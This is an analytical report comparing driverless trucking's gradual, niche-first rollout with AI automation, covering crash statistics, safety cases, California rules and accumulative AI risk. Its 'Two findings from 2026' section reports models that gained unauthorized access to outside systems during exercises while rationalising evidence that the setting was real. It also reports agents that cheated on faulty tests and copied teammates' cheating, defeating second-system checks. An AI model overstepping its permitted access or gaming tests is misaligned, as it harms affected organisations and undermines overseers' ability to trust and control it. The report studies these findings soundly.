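With p at one-half, a job has to be longer than 40 minutes to be worth handing over. The break-even length falls to about 18 minutes at 0.8 and 13 minutes with a perfect AI. For an eight-hour job, a perfect AI cuts the person's time to 130 minutes, including 120 minutes of review. A better model can't reduce that further, so the firm can only make reviews quicker or skip some of them, and skipping reviews becomes more tempting as the AI makes fewer mistakes.

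This may help explain why entry-level jobs went first. Firms have long given new programmers small, well-described pieces of work and had a senior colleague review the result. They were therefore already paying for the hand-off, and replacing the junior programmer with AI adds very little to its cost. Less-than-truckload carriers have the same advantage with highway-only trucks. The explanation fits the payroll pattern, in which hiring of young people fell while experienced workers kept their jobs, but no study in this report tests it directly.

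It also leaves firms with a problem that truck carriers don't have. Senior programmers learned to review code by writing it as juniors. A firm that stops hiring beginners saves money now but will be short of reviewers in about ten years, unless AI can review code by then.

### How far trucking is a guide

Trucking is a good guide to what holds AI back inside a single workplace. In trucking, as in office and software work, the machine does the middle of the job while people do the beginning and end, and the cost of those human parts determines which work is worth handing over. Someone also has to answer for the result. Paccar insisted on observers in Aurora's trucks, and a person has to answer to the auditors when a company's accounts are wrong, even if a chatbot prepared them. Fitting the machine into existing work also takes time. Models that succeed when given a clear brief and a folder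 of files do much worse when they have to find the brief in old emails.

Trucking is a poor guide to how quickly AI can reach office and software work. A driverless truck costs more than an ordinary one and drives only the roads its maker has prepared it for, and Aurora's contractor can build about 1,000 a year. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic made Fable 5.2 available to all its users at once, at $8 per million input tokens (pieces of words) and $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The same release reached programmers, illustrators and accountants, whereas an improvement in city driving helps truck carriers and almost nobody else.

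The need for hardware can hold back automation even when machines can do the work. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) found that robots can already do three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, though mostly in limited settings, and rated driving as highly exposed. But robots are cheap enough to compete with people on only 0.3 percent of job tasks. If their prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10 percent.

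Copies of software still cost money. Kan and colleagues point out that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive for many tasks, and the projects in the Remote Labor Index cost up to $150 each to attempt. But nobody has to raise that money in advance or recover it over nine years, as the owner of a long-haul tractor does. A manager can try AI on one report and drop the idea if it fails. Self-driving cars needed more than two decades of use and improvement, but that cycle can run much faster when a failed attempt takes an hour and costs a few dollars.

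The evidence mostly supports the view that AI automates individual tasks before whole jobs. Even Epoch, which chose its own tasks and has every reason to want them done cheaply, has handed only one of them over to AI, and only in part. The narrower claim that AI automates the easiest tasks first holds up only if "easy" means that the work takes little effort to check and mistakes do little harm. How quick or simple a person finds a task is a weak guide to either. Automating task by task doesn't protect every job, since an entry-level job may consist almost entirely of the tasks that are automated first.

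Measures of the speed of automation differ. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, while the employment gap for young workers grew by four percentage points in 11 months. Forecasts by Epoch AI researchers have so far been neither too fast nor too slow. Early in 2026, one of them, Anson Ho, tried to have AI do his job, and it failed on every task. According to Epoch AI, he gave AI a 5 percent chance of analyzing data and writing a publishable article on it by the end of the year, and an even chance by late 2028 or early 2029. In November the models were still falling short.

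Payrolls would change slowly even if AI could already do whole jobs, because firms take time to reorganize and prefer to shrink by not hiring. They would also change slowly if the last tasks in each job are as hard to automate as the bottleneck view predicts. The data so far fit both explanations, though they lead to very different forecasts. A firm waiting for AI to handle the last tasks has little reason to reorganize until then, and Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, gives a reason to expect a long wait in many jobs. He thinks Fable 5.2 comes close to matching human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, but adds that using a computer is only one task among many in most jobs.

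The trucking pattern probably fits some office jobs much better than others. An auditor's mistake may surface years later, in court, so a firm that hands audits to AI has to show beforehand that serious errors will be very rare, as Kodiak must for highway driving. An illustrator's client can see at once whether a drawing will do and ask for another if it won't. A forecast about illustrators based on what AI can do this year could therefore be out of date by the next release.

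## What driving a narrow route teaches about safety

Kodiak and Aurora both learned in easier conditions, Kodiak by hauling sand on private roads and Aurora by driving Interstate 45 only on clear days. Engineers can list most of the hazards on one dry route, and the truck passes the same exits and bridges repeatedly. Aurora drove most of its first 100,000 driverless miles between Dallas and Houston, where 100,000 miles equals about 400 one-way trips. If something goes wrong, the truck can pull onto the shoulder and wait for help.

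A small fleet also limits the damage a mistake can do. Avride, which runs self-driving cars in Texas, recalled the software in 223 cars in August 2026, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*. The cars could change lanes without keeping a safe distance, and federal investigators had already identified 16 crashes. A carmaker that found the same fault in a popular model might have to reach hundreds of thousands of owners.

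Learning about safety from a narrow route works only if a small fleet encounters enough problems to learn from and the lessons also apply to the next route.

### How much 440,000 miles can prove

Aurora (2026) reported nearly 440,000 driverless miles by the end of June, and Aurora says its trucks have had "zero Aurora Driver-attributed collisions". Suppose, to begin with, that they had no crashes at all. If crashes happen at random at a rate of r per mile, the chance of driving N miles without one is e⁻ʳᴺ. That chance drops to 5 percent when r × N is about 3, so with 95 percent confidence

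r < 3 / N

The statistical rule of three puts the upper limit on the crash rate at 6.8 per million miles after 440,000 miles without a crash. A truck that crashed more often than that would very probably have crashed by now, but any lower rate is consistent with the record.

Human truckers do much better than 6.8. The table uses rounded rates from federal statistics for the early 2020s, which count every crash involving a large truck, whoever caused it. The last two columns assume each truck drives 4,000 miles a week, a little less than the average in AllInvestView's *Aurora Innovation Inc. Class A Common Stock* for trucks hauling for the carrier Werner.

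| Crashes involving a large truck | Human rate per 100 million miles | Chance of none in 440,000 miles at that rate | Crash-free miles needed to match it | With 200 trucks | With 1,000 trucks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal | 1.7 | 99% | 176 million | 4.2 years | 10 months |
| Injury | 35 | 86% | 8.6 million | 11 weeks | 15 days |
| Any that police recorded | 160 | 49% | 1.9 million | 16 days | 3 days |

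Average human truckers would have about an even chance of driving as far as Aurora's trucks without a police-reported crash. Their odds would be better on Aurora's routes, because interstates are safer per mile than most roads. A fair comparison on interstates would therefore take more miles than the table shows.

The test in the first row is also hard to pass. Over 176 million miles, average truckers would have about three fatal crashes, but the driverless fleet must have none. A fleet that was twice as safe as average truckers would pass only 22 percent of the time. For such a fleet to have an 80 percent chance of showing that it is no worse than human drivers, the test would have to cover about 1.1 billion miles and allow up to 12 fatal crashes. That would take 1,000 trucks five and a half years, or 200 trucks more than 27 years.

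*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 paper by Kalra and Paddock of the American policy institute RAND, made this kind of calculation famous. They used the death rate for all American vehicles and arrived at about 275 million miles without a death. Harder questions, such as whether a machine is slightly better than a person, required many more miles. They concluded that test driving alone can't show that a car is safe before it goes on sale. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles, and Fortune (2016) quoted Paddock as saying that even 10 million would not support statistical conclusions.

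One way around the problem is to count minor crashes, which accumulate within weeks, and estimate fatal crashes from them. Roughly one in 95 police-recorded truck crashes is fatal. But that ratio reflects human mistakes, so it may not hold for driverless trucks. A truck that never gets tired might have very few minor crashes and still have a fatal crash once in 50 million miles.

The rule of three also assumes that the same driver covered all the miles in the same conditions. But Aurora added night driving and bad weather and changed the software along the way. The trucks it launched in July are a new make of tractor with new hardware, so they have hardly any driverless miles of their own.

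### Crashes that someone else caused

Aurora's own word, "attributed", makes its claim narrower than "no collisions". Aurora's *Detecting and Responding to a Sideswipe* describes a vehicle that veered into the left side of a trailer at over 65 miles an hour while Aurora's system was driving the truck with a human operator on board. Nobody would blame the truck, so a similar crash on a driverless run would leave the record of attributed collisions at zero.

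Federal crash reports suggest that most crashes involving self-driving vehicles are of this type. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) analyzed 1,493 crashes that companies reported to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) between July 2021 and June 2025. Light vehicles accounted for 1,437 of them. In 97 percent of their rear-end crashes, another vehicle ran into the self-driving one. In about 60 percent of crashes with the system engaged, the self-driving vehicle was stopped.

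Leaving out crashes attributed to other drivers is fair up to a point. But a truck that brakes hard for a plastic bag may share the blame when somebody hits it from behind, and Aurora decides how to attribute its own collisions. A count of collisions the truck caused should also be compared with the collisions human truckers caused, not with all the collisions they were in. If truckers caused a third of the fatal crashes they were in, their rate would be about 0.57 per 100 million miles, and a driverless fleet would need to drive about 530 million miles without causing a fatal crash to show that its rate was lower.

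The federal reports can't settle Aurora's case. Only 37 of the 1,493 crashes involved a heavy vehicle, and Wiacek's figures don't identify the company. Aurora's driverless service had been running for only two months when the period ended, so most of those trucks must have had a safety driver. The reports also lack the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. Espeland (2026) warns that *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation*, another NHTSA presentation from the same data, makes no safety claims. NHTSA has also acknowledged that companies sometimes reported driver-assistance systems as self-driving ones, and vice versa. The reports are much more useful for learning how these vehicles crash than for ranking companies.

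### Safety cases

Developers can't wait until their trucks have driven a billion miles, so they rely on safety cases. A safety case breaks one broad claim into smaller ones that can each be tested. For example, the claim that a truck can handle a blown tire might be split into claims that it detects the blowout, stays in its lane, finds a shoulder and warns the traffic behind. Engineers then support each claim with evidence, such as track tests.

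Aurora's top claim, stated in a release before its launch, is that its trucks are "acceptably safe to operate on public roads". Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) organizes the argument under five principles: the vehicle should be proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy. When Paccar asked for observers in the trucks, Chris Urmson replied that the safety case covered nearly 10,000 requirements and 2.7 million tests, according to Dallas Innovates' *Aurora Puts ‘Observers’ Back Behind Wheel of Its Self-Driving Trucks*. Aurora's trucks had driven just over 6,000 driverless miles at that point, so nearly all the evidence came from sources other than driverless driving.

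A safety case is a better basis for a launch than the mileage was, because an engineer who doubts the truck's backup brakes can look up the test that is supposed to cover them. It also requires a company to write down what it has not yet shown, which is why Kodiak has been able to publish its progress.

But the company writes the claims, picks the tests and decides when the evidence is good enough. Kodiak publishes a percentage it calls the Autonomy Readiness Measure, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026). It measures how much of the safety case is complete, not how safe the truck is. A 99 percent complete case with as many requirements as Aurora's would still have about 100 of them open. Amy Witherite, a Texas traffic-safety lawyer, complained to Government Technology that Aurora's public report lacked specifics. NHTSA lists such reports on its website, but that does not mean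 it has approved them.

A safety case can't cover a hazard that nobody thought of. A narrow route helps because it has fewer hazards and the engineers can drive it themselves.

### Simulators and safety drivers

Much of the evidence comes from simulation. Aurora's *Preventing Fatal Collisions* describes scenarios based on a federal catalog of crash types and on the record of collisions that human drivers had between Dallas and Houston. Aurora's engineers have generated millions of variations from the federal catalog. A simulator can safely repeat a deadly situation thousands of times, changing the speed or the weather each time, whereas a truck might need decades on the road to meet the same situation twice.

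Replaying human crashes in a simulator mainly tests whether a computer would avoid human mistakes. It can also test how the computer reacts to other drivers' mistakes, which matters a great deal on a highway. It is a poor way to find mistakes that only a computer would make, such as the one in 2022, when TuSimple's truck swerved into a barrier because its software had acted on an outdated command. The simulated drivers are also only as realistic as programmers can make them, and engineers still have to learn from real roads how often each situation comes up.

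Supervised driving provides some of that. Aurora's trucks had covered about three million miles with safety drivers before the launch, nearly seven times their driverless total in June 2026. Those miles show what the truck will encounter but are much weaker evidence of what it would do alone. Whenever the safety driver takes over, the engineers have to work out, usually in the simulator, what would have happened otherwise.

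In the sideswipe, the system recognized the collision at once, but the human operator took control, slowed down and pulled over. Aurora says that a truck with an empty cab would do the same while a specialist in its command center called for help. That may well be true, but this collision didn't test it because the operator took over.

Safety drivers don't catch everything, and they can't always prevent a crash that somebody else starts. All 16 of Avride's crashes happened with a monitor in the driver's seat. In May 2022 a passing truck moved into the lane of a supervised Waymo truck on Interstate 45 near Ennis, Texas, on the road Aurora now drives, and didn't stop. According to *Behind the scenes of Waymo’s worst automated truck crash*, the crash caused moderate injuries and showed how unprepared local officials and police were for a self-driving truck. A developer can learn from such a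 crash before it removes the driver, and whatever it works out with the police would be useful on almost any other road.

### What carries over to a new road or a new truck

Aurora went from one driverless route to ten in about nine months. In February it told shareholders that its system was "sufficiently generalized" to begin expanding across the southern states. That is believable for interstates, which are much alike, but Aurora had to validate driving in bad weather separately from driving in good weather.

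In June, Waabi (2026) announced that software it had trained to drive a Peterbilt could also drive a Volvo truck with different sensors and controls, on highways and on city streets. Waabi says the software needed no retraining and no new data, real or simulated, and that the truck needed no human intervention from the first mile.

If so, it is impressive engineering, because moving to a new vehicle has usually required new data and retraining. But the announcement gives no mileage. By the rule of three, even 1,000 miles without an intervention would be compatible with a true rate of one every 333 miles, which is far too high for a truck with nobody in the cab.

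Waabi's result is about driving skill, and evidence of safety is harder to transfer. A different truck has different brakes, steering and ways of breaking down, and the safety case has to cover them even if the software drives equally well. Aurora closed its safety case again for the International trucks before running them with no one on board, and Kodiak keeps separate cases for sand roads and highways. Both companies in effect treat a safe record in one operating domain as only partial evidence of safety in the next.

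The harder problem is events that rarely happen on the narrow route. A hazard that comes up once in a million miles had only a 36 percent chance of appearing in Aurora's first 440,000 miles. If there are 100 different hazards that rare, the trucks have probably met about 36 of them. More driving on the same road will eventually expose the trucks to the rest, but not to hazards that don't occur there.

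### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo has come closest to answering RAND's objection with actual driving. In *Traffic Injury Prevention*, its researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85 percent fewer crashes that caused serious injuries or deaths, and 92 percent fewer that injured pedestrians. Waymo produced these figures itself, but it had to report its crashes to NHTSA, so outsiders can check much of the count.

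The distance is only about a fifth of RAND's 275 million miles, too short for the study to show much about deaths alone. The study also covers surface streets, so it isn't evidence about freeways, let alone trucks. It is still somewhat encouraging for truck developers, because it shows that a driverless fleet can grow large enough for its injury rates to be measured, and that the results can be good.

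In the autumn of 2025, after Waymo had already driven more than 100 million driverless miles, Austin's school district reported at least 19 cases in which the company's cars had passed school buses with their stop signals out. Texas law requires drivers to stop for these buses. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), NHTSA opened an investigation in October, and in December Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software.

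A car can illegally pass a stopped school bus many times without hitting a child, so a low crash rate doesn't guarantee that it obeys the rule. Children board buses for only a couple of hours on school days, so a car might encounter a stopped bus only occasionally. People noticed Waymo's failures to stop while it had a few thousand cars, as the argument for starting small would predict, but those people worked for a school district and were watching the buses.

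A driverless truck could take the interstate from Dallas to Houston every day for years without its engineers finding out whether it stops for school buses, because interstates don't have school bus stops. It could then encounter a stopped school bus on the road to a warehouse. Engineers know about school buses and can simulate them, so a good safety case should include them before the truck leaves the highway, but engineers can't simulate situations they haven't thought of.

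### Releasing AI models in stages

AI companies have tried something similar. In 2019 OpenAI worried that people would misuse GPT-2, a program that writes text, so it released the program in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest. The smaller versions were public for months before the largest came out, which gave OpenAI time to look for problems. When it released the largest, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

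A staged release usually limits who can use a model or how capable it is, but does little to limit what people ask of it. It is more like letting a few customers drive a truck anywhere than like limiting the truck to one highway. It can also miss the important cases. A small group of trusted testers may include nobody who wants to do harm, just as a truck that drives only on the interstate encounters no school buses.

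The rule of three applies to models as well. If a company tests a model in a million conversations and finds no dangerous answers, the rate could still be as high as three in a million. At 100 million conversations a day, that would mean 300 dangerous answers. An AI company can gather evidence much faster than a truck company, because a million conversations may take it minutes, while Aurora needed 14 months for its 440,000 miles. But a truck crash is hard to overlook, while a person who follows bad advice from a chatbot may never tell the company what happened.

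## How fast risk builds up as the niche widens

A fleet of driverless trucks can have a clean record because it drives well or because it drives very little. The harm it does in a year is

R = m × h

where m is the number of miles it drives and h is the harm per mile. While m is small, R stays small for almost any plausible h.

Deaths are the easiest harm to count. *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026), from the insurer-funded safety institute IIHS, reports that 5,340 people died in crashes involving large trucks in 2024. Large trucks drove about 330 billion miles that year, so the rate was 1.62 deaths per 100 million miles. The value of m is again assumed to be 4,000 miles a week for each truck, or 208,000 a year. That is demanding but possible, since Aurora told investors in late 2025 that its busiest driverless truck had covered nearly 18,000 miles in a month.

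The table uses the same two fleet sizes as before, 200 trucks and 1,000. The injury rate, 37 trucks in injury crashes per 100 million miles, comes from the National Safety Council's *Large Trucks*.

| In one year | 200 trucks | 1,000 trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 42 million | 208 million |
| Trucks in injury crashes, at the human rate | 15 | 77 |
| Deaths, at the human rate | 0.7 | 3.4 |
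| Chance of no deaths, at the human rate | 51% | 3% |
| Deaths, at ten times the human rate | 7 | 34 |

At the human rate, most of these deaths would have happened anyway, because people would otherwise have driven the same freight. The total might even fall a little, because about 17 percent of the people killed in truck crashes in 2024 were in a truck, and a driverless truck's cab would be empty.

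The last row matters because Aurora's death-free record can't rule it out. A truck ten times as deadly as human truckers would have had a 93 percent chance of driving the same 440,000 miles without killing anyone, but only about a 20 percent chance of avoiding an injury crash.

### New roads and new weather

The table uses the same h for every mile, but h depends on where and when the truck drives. IIHS's *Large trucks* describes interstates as the safest roads. In 2024, 30 percent of deaths in truck crashes occurred on interstates and other freeways. If those roads carried half of all truck miles, which is a rough guess, the rate was about 0.96 deaths per 100 million miles on freeways and 2.26 everywhere else.

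At those rates, the 12 miles off the interstate on Aurora's planned Detmar route account for a fifth of the distance but 37 percent of the expected deaths.

That assumes the trucks drive as well as people on both kinds of road, which may not be true when they first start driving off the highway. Suppose 1,000 trucks match human drivers on freeways, where they would kill about two people a year. The company then moves a tenth of their miles to other roads, where the trucks are at first five times as dangerous as human drivers. Expected deaths roughly double to just over four a year, even though the number of trucks and the total miles stay the same.

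Aurora has widened its operating domain one software release at a time, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora Expands Driverless Network for Runs to Phoenix*. Each release could have raised h, but not necessarily by as much as the same change in conditions would for a human driver. A computer doesn't get sleepy and a laser sensor works in the dark, so driving at night may add little to h for a driverless truck. Rain probably adds more, because a wet road can double the braking distance whoever is driving.

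### The same driver in every cab

A thousand driverless trucks running the same software release will tend to make the same mistake whenever they meet the same conditions, which engineers call correlated failure. Human truckers' mistakes are mostly unrelated. For example, one driver falling asleep doesn't make the others more likely to.

Suppose half of the 3.4 deaths a year in the table come from unrelated mistakes, and the other half come from a single flaw that matters only in a kind of ice storm that arrives one year in twenty. In 19 years out of 20, the fleet kills about 1.7 people and looks twice as safe as human truckers. In the other year it kills about 36. If all the deaths were unrelated, the chance of even ten in one year would be about 1 in 400. The long-run average is the same in both cases, so we can't tell them apart from the average or from a few good years.

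The split is invented, and nobody knows how much of a real truck's risk is of this kind. Shared software also has a large advantage, because one repair fixes every truck. Waymo could correct its cars' behavior around school buses with a single update, and no one can do that for human drivers. A company can also park all its trucks when the forecast is bad. That becomes harder as the fleet grows, because a shipper that depends on 1,000 trucks will object more to losing them for a week than a shipper trying out five.

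### California's rules

For about a decade, California barred self-driving vehicles weighing more than 10,000 pounds. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary, contrasts California with Texas, where driverless trucking advanced significantly over the same period. In 2023, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have kept driverless heavy trucks off the state's roads, as Mishra (2026) reported for Reuters, and the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) continued working on rules to allow them.

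The ban ended on April 28, 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets out the new rules. Before a company can apply to run a commercial service, it must test its trucks for 500,000 miles with a safety driver, then for another 500,000 without one, and prepare a safety case. The driverless phase is longer than the total distance Aurora's driverless trucks had covered by June.

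The mileage is a weaker filter than it sounds, because a truck with five times the human rate of injury crashes would still have a 40 percent chance of finishing a 500,000-mile phase without one. The DMV can also now limit a company's fleet size, locations, speed and weather when safety requires it, which fits the problem better. A cap on the fleet holds down m, and the other limits keep the trucks in conditions where h is better known. Companies must also report hard braking, system failures and stuck vehicles, all of which happen far more often than crashes.

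Aurora and Kodiak received the first permits in August. According to Popa (2026), in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*, the trucks must have a safety driver and stay off roads with speed limits of 25 miles an hour or less unless they are on a direct route between destinations.

Days earlier, on August 5, the Teamsters had asked a state court to throw the rules out. They mainly argue that the DMV avoided a full study of the economic effects by using a shortcut meant for minor changes, those with less than $50 million in costs or benefits in the first year (Teamsters, 2026). The DMV had put the cost at $5.8 million. The union estimates $288 million in direct costs, or $576 million with indirect ones, because it expects truck companies to spend heavily on buildings, vehicles, test drivers and technicians (Riquelmy, *Union sues California over plans to fast-track autonomous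 trucks*). *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they're suing to stop it* (2026), an opinion piece from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the union's new course "obstructionist".

Whoever is right about the $50 million, a test that covers only the first year is badly suited to a technology that starts in a niche. The union says the trucks could eventually eliminate more than 200,000 driving jobs in California, and it mocks the DMV for claiming that none would go. The DMV could well be right about the first year, since every truck with a permit has a person at the wheel, but any losses will come after the period the test covers.

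### Does a slow start give regulators time?

California's experience supports both answers. The state could watch Texas for a year after Aurora launched there before adopting its own rules, which were stricter than those it might have written in 2021, when the DMV started drafting, according to FreightWaves' *Teamsters suit tests California's driverless truck rules*. But in the meantime, the companies found customers, ordered trucks and learned to operate in the South. Trucking Dive noted that the industry's association now promotes the southern states as a top area for expansion because of their rules. California's ban delayed the trucks' arrival there but had little effect on whether trucking companies came to rely on them elsewhere.

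California took about five years to draft its rules. If a fleet of 200 trucks doubled every year, a regulator who started drafting at the outset and took as long would finish with 6,400 on the road. At the rate for human drivers, those trucks would be involved in about 22 deaths a year, up from less than one. The regulator would have had plenty of time, but shippers would already have arranged their warehouses around the trucks before the rules were finished.

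The rules are also easy to undo. While running for governor in 2026, Xavier Becerra promised the Teamsters he would reverse them. Covington (2026), another law firm, reported in May that leading state and federal policymakers had promised to overturn or negate them. Federal action could either require a person in every truck or stop states from requiring one. In November, *What fleets should know about autonomous trucking* (Clark, 2026) still listed regulatory changes among the factors that would determine how quickly fleets adopt the trucks.

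### Risks that feed on each other

Philosophers who study existential risk, meaning the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential, have had a similar argument about AI. Most pictured one sudden disaster. Toby Ord, for example, wrote that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh called this the decisive view and proposed an accumulative one, in which smaller harms, usually treated as problems of ethics or social policy, could build up until they pass a critical threshold. Her main scenario combines manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and the loss of rights, each of which weakens a society's ability to cope with the others.

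In the truck example, the thousandth truck causes about as much crash harm as the first, so R rises in proportion to m. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, h also rises with m. If every doubling of AI use also raised the harm per use by half, five doublings would multiply use by 32 and total harm by 243. A low early total would then be an even worse guide to later totals than it is for trucks.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a related process in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). People influence companies, culture and governments partly because these need them to work, buy, vote and take part. As AI does more of what people did, institutions would have less reason to serve them, even without a hostile AI system or a single breakthrough. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models such a path, in which AI displaces workers until many can't afford basic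 needs. Because there would be no single faulty system to fix, much of the protection would have to come from how society adopts AI and supports people.

The harms Kasirzadeh describes still end in a collapse, which Ord could call the decisive moment, but the distinction is still useful. A regulator who tests each new model for the ability to cause a disaster would miss a danger that no single model poses.

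Jedlička (2026) raises a more serious objection to both papers in *Why do we need social singularity?* He argues that they include feedback that makes the risks worse but leave out feedback that would slow them down. In their scenarios, people don't organize, strike, sue or vote anybody out as disaster approaches, which he considers implausible given the history of earlier technologies. The Teamsters' lawsuit is a small example of the resistance he thinks is missing. He isn't wholly reassured by this, because he expects that conflict over AI could itself cause serious disruption.

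How much people can achieve by resisting depends on how much leverage they keep. A truckers' strike works because freight stops without truckers. If the bottleneck view is right and people keep the last essential tasks in most jobs, they also keep much of their bargaining power, and the gradual disempowerment Kulveit describes stalls. If machines eventually take those tasks too, it could go a long way. Gradual disempowerment, like the transfer hubs, therefore depends on whether automation stays in its niche.

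### Two findings from 2026

An AI model is harder to keep within its operating domain than a driverless truck is. In September, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computer systems during security exercises. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. A driverless truck must be able to detect when it has left its domain. The models had plenty of evidence that they had left theirs, but they mostly explained it away.

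One model tested whether the internet it could reach was real and decided that it was in a replica. It later realized its mistake and stopped. When Anthropic reran the model from points in the record of that run, it usually kept going. Another model, Claude Mythos 5, continued even after Anthropic edited the record to make it more obvious that the surroundings were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them finish the task. A truck that measures rain with a sensor doesn't have this problem to the same degree, because the goal of reaching Houston doesn't affect the sensor's reading.

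Anthropic's tests before release did not reveal this failure. None of them had combined mixed signals about whether the setting was real with an exercise that had no permitted solution. The failure seems rare, since a search of about 481 million records found only these four incidents. The models were also running without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public products.

AI systems can fail together because they copy one another, which trucks don't do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by breaking a rule against cheating. Of the agents working alone, 7 percent cheated, compared with 94 percent of those that saw that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work.

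Companies often rely on a second system to catch the first one's mistakes, but this check can fail if the second system copies the first. If two agents each cheat 7 percent of the time independently, both cheat in about 0.5 percent of cases. If the second agent sees that the first one's cheat was accepted and copies it 94 percent of the time, both cheat in 6.6 percent of cases, about 13 times as often.

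Vaid also connected agents in networks of 256, where each could see the work of six neighbors and no work was labeled as having passed. He planted one cheater in each network. The share of agents cheating on the first problem grew from 11 to 30 percent in three rounds, but only to 12 percent when honest agents posted warnings. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the habit did not always last. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never copied the cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts. They also covered only programming problems.

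### When starting small reduces risk

The trucks in the earlier example are five times as dangerous as human drivers off the highway. If all 1,000 worked there full time, they would kill about 23 people a year. If the company sent only 20, the expected number of deaths would be about 0.5. Those 20 trucks would also be in seven or eight injury crashes that year, compared with one or two for human drivers in their place. The company would know that something was wrong and could bring the 20 trucks back to the highway without upsetting many customers, so in this case a slow start prevents most of the harm.

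The slow start works because the flaw shows up often, somebody counts the injuries, and the company can easily pull back. Running 20 trucks in a mild winter would not reveal the ice-storm flaw, and the company would add the other 980 with more confidence than before. The slow start would then only delay the harm until the fleet was large enough to cause a lot of it. Engineers would do better to test the trucks in ice-storm conditions, on a test track or in a colder state.

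Aurora can grow only as fast as a factory builds its trucks. This limit also makes its expansion safer, though nobody designed it for that purpose. Software companies don't have to build each copy, so they have less reason to start with a few customers and a clear limit on what the system can reach.

Kasirzadeh and Kulveit worry about harms that build up across a whole economy, such as lost bargaining power and systems that are hard to switch off. No one has figures for these harms comparable to the deaths per mile that IIHS publishes. IIHS can calculate that rate because police record fatal crashes and the government estimates mileage. An economic study of the kind the Teamsters want would be a start, if California repeated it as the fleet grew.
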